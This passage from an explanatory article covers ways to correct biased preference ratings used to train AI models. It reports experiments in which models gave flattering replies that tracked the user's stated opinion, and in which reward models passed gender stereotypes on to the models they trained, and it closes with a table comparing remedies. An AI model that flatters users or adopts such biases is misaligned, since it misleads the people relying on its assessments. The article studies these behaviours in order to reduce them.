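| | Helpfulness (weight 1) | Accuracy (weight 0.5) | Sycophancy | Reward at +0.6 | Reward at −0.6 |
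|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering reply | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Honest reply | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The flattering reply scores higher with the original weights and lower with the new ones. Nobody had to collect new ratings or find out which raters wanted to be flattered.

Gaebler and colleagues found a positive weight on sycophancy in one of the three models they studied, Google's Gemma 3, even though the principles guiding its preferences discourage sycophancy. They then penalised sycophancy in all three and asked the trained models to mark the same piece of writing twice, once after the user said he liked it and once after he said he disliked it. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two marks, even for written arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the AI judge made scoring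 errors.

Penalizing all praise would also penalize the praise a good story deserves, so the AI judge tests whether the praise depends on the user's opinion. It removes any sign of that opinion from the prompt, gets a new reply and checks whether the assessment has changed. If the model praises the story equally without knowing what the user thinks, the test doesn't count the praise as sycophantic. It also leaves open how gently the model should treat an author whose story is bad.

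Written criteria can also limit a bias that the developer hasn't found. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes and passed them on to the models they were used to train, while models trained with written criteria changed little. The criteria covered whether a model treated men and women differently, but not which of them it favoured, so the reward couldn't directly favour stereotyped recommendations. By the same reasoning, if the criteria had no item for recommending a particular restaurant, it would be hard for a model to learn to recommend it from the owner's ratings, whether or not she believed them.

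That restriction is also the method's main drawback, because the reward can't easily reflect a legitimate preference that nobody thought to include. The developer also decides which behaviours to penalise, so its own stake could influence the weights, for example by rewarding responses that keep people talking. An outsider who saw the weights could at least object to them, which is harder with an ordinary reward model.

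The experiments used preferences from AI models, not from people with a stake in the result. The researchers also trained each model on the best of a fixed set of replies. Reinforcement learning would optimize more strongly for high scores and might expose weaknesses in the criteria that this training did not.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Kind of stake addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
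| Disinterested raters | Any stake the new raters don't share | People with no stake split about evenly on flattery, but nobody compared them with flattered users | Lost context and privacy |
| Hiding whose side an output favours | Loyalty, or material gain tied to a source | People who learned their side late in a mock lawsuit were less divided | Hides useful information about the source; fails when the text reveals the side |
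| Accuracy incentives | Loyalty and small material stakes, mainly when raters misreport | Payments cut partisan gaps in two survey studies; larger bonuses did not reduce wishful thinking about wheat prices | Needs checked answers; a large stake can outweigh the payment |
| Ratings after the consequences | Self-image or material gain, when results are hard to deny | Liang and colleagues: regret fell from 64% to 23%, with simulated ratings in training | Delay, missing ratings and the influence of luck |
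| Panels balanced between sides | Loyalty, when the sides want opposite results | X uses the rule at scale, but not to train AI | Can reject correct answers; several raters per output; conformity if agreement earns rewards |
| Debate between AI systems | Possibly loyalty or self-image; tested only on prior beliefs | Rahman and colleagues: about seven points more accurate in both belief groups | About 11 minutes per judgement; needs a question with a correct answer |
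| Discounting suspect comparisons | Stakes that the conversation reveals | Horter and colleagues: 67.6% correct against 1.8%, with simulated errors unrelated to stakes | Fails if the AI judge can't recognise the bias; may overrule legitimate preferences |
| Written criteria | Self-image, and other stakes that reward a behaviour the developer can name | Gaebler and colleagues: less sycophancy in three models, with AI preferences | Ignores preferences outside the criteria; gives the developer more control over what counts as good |
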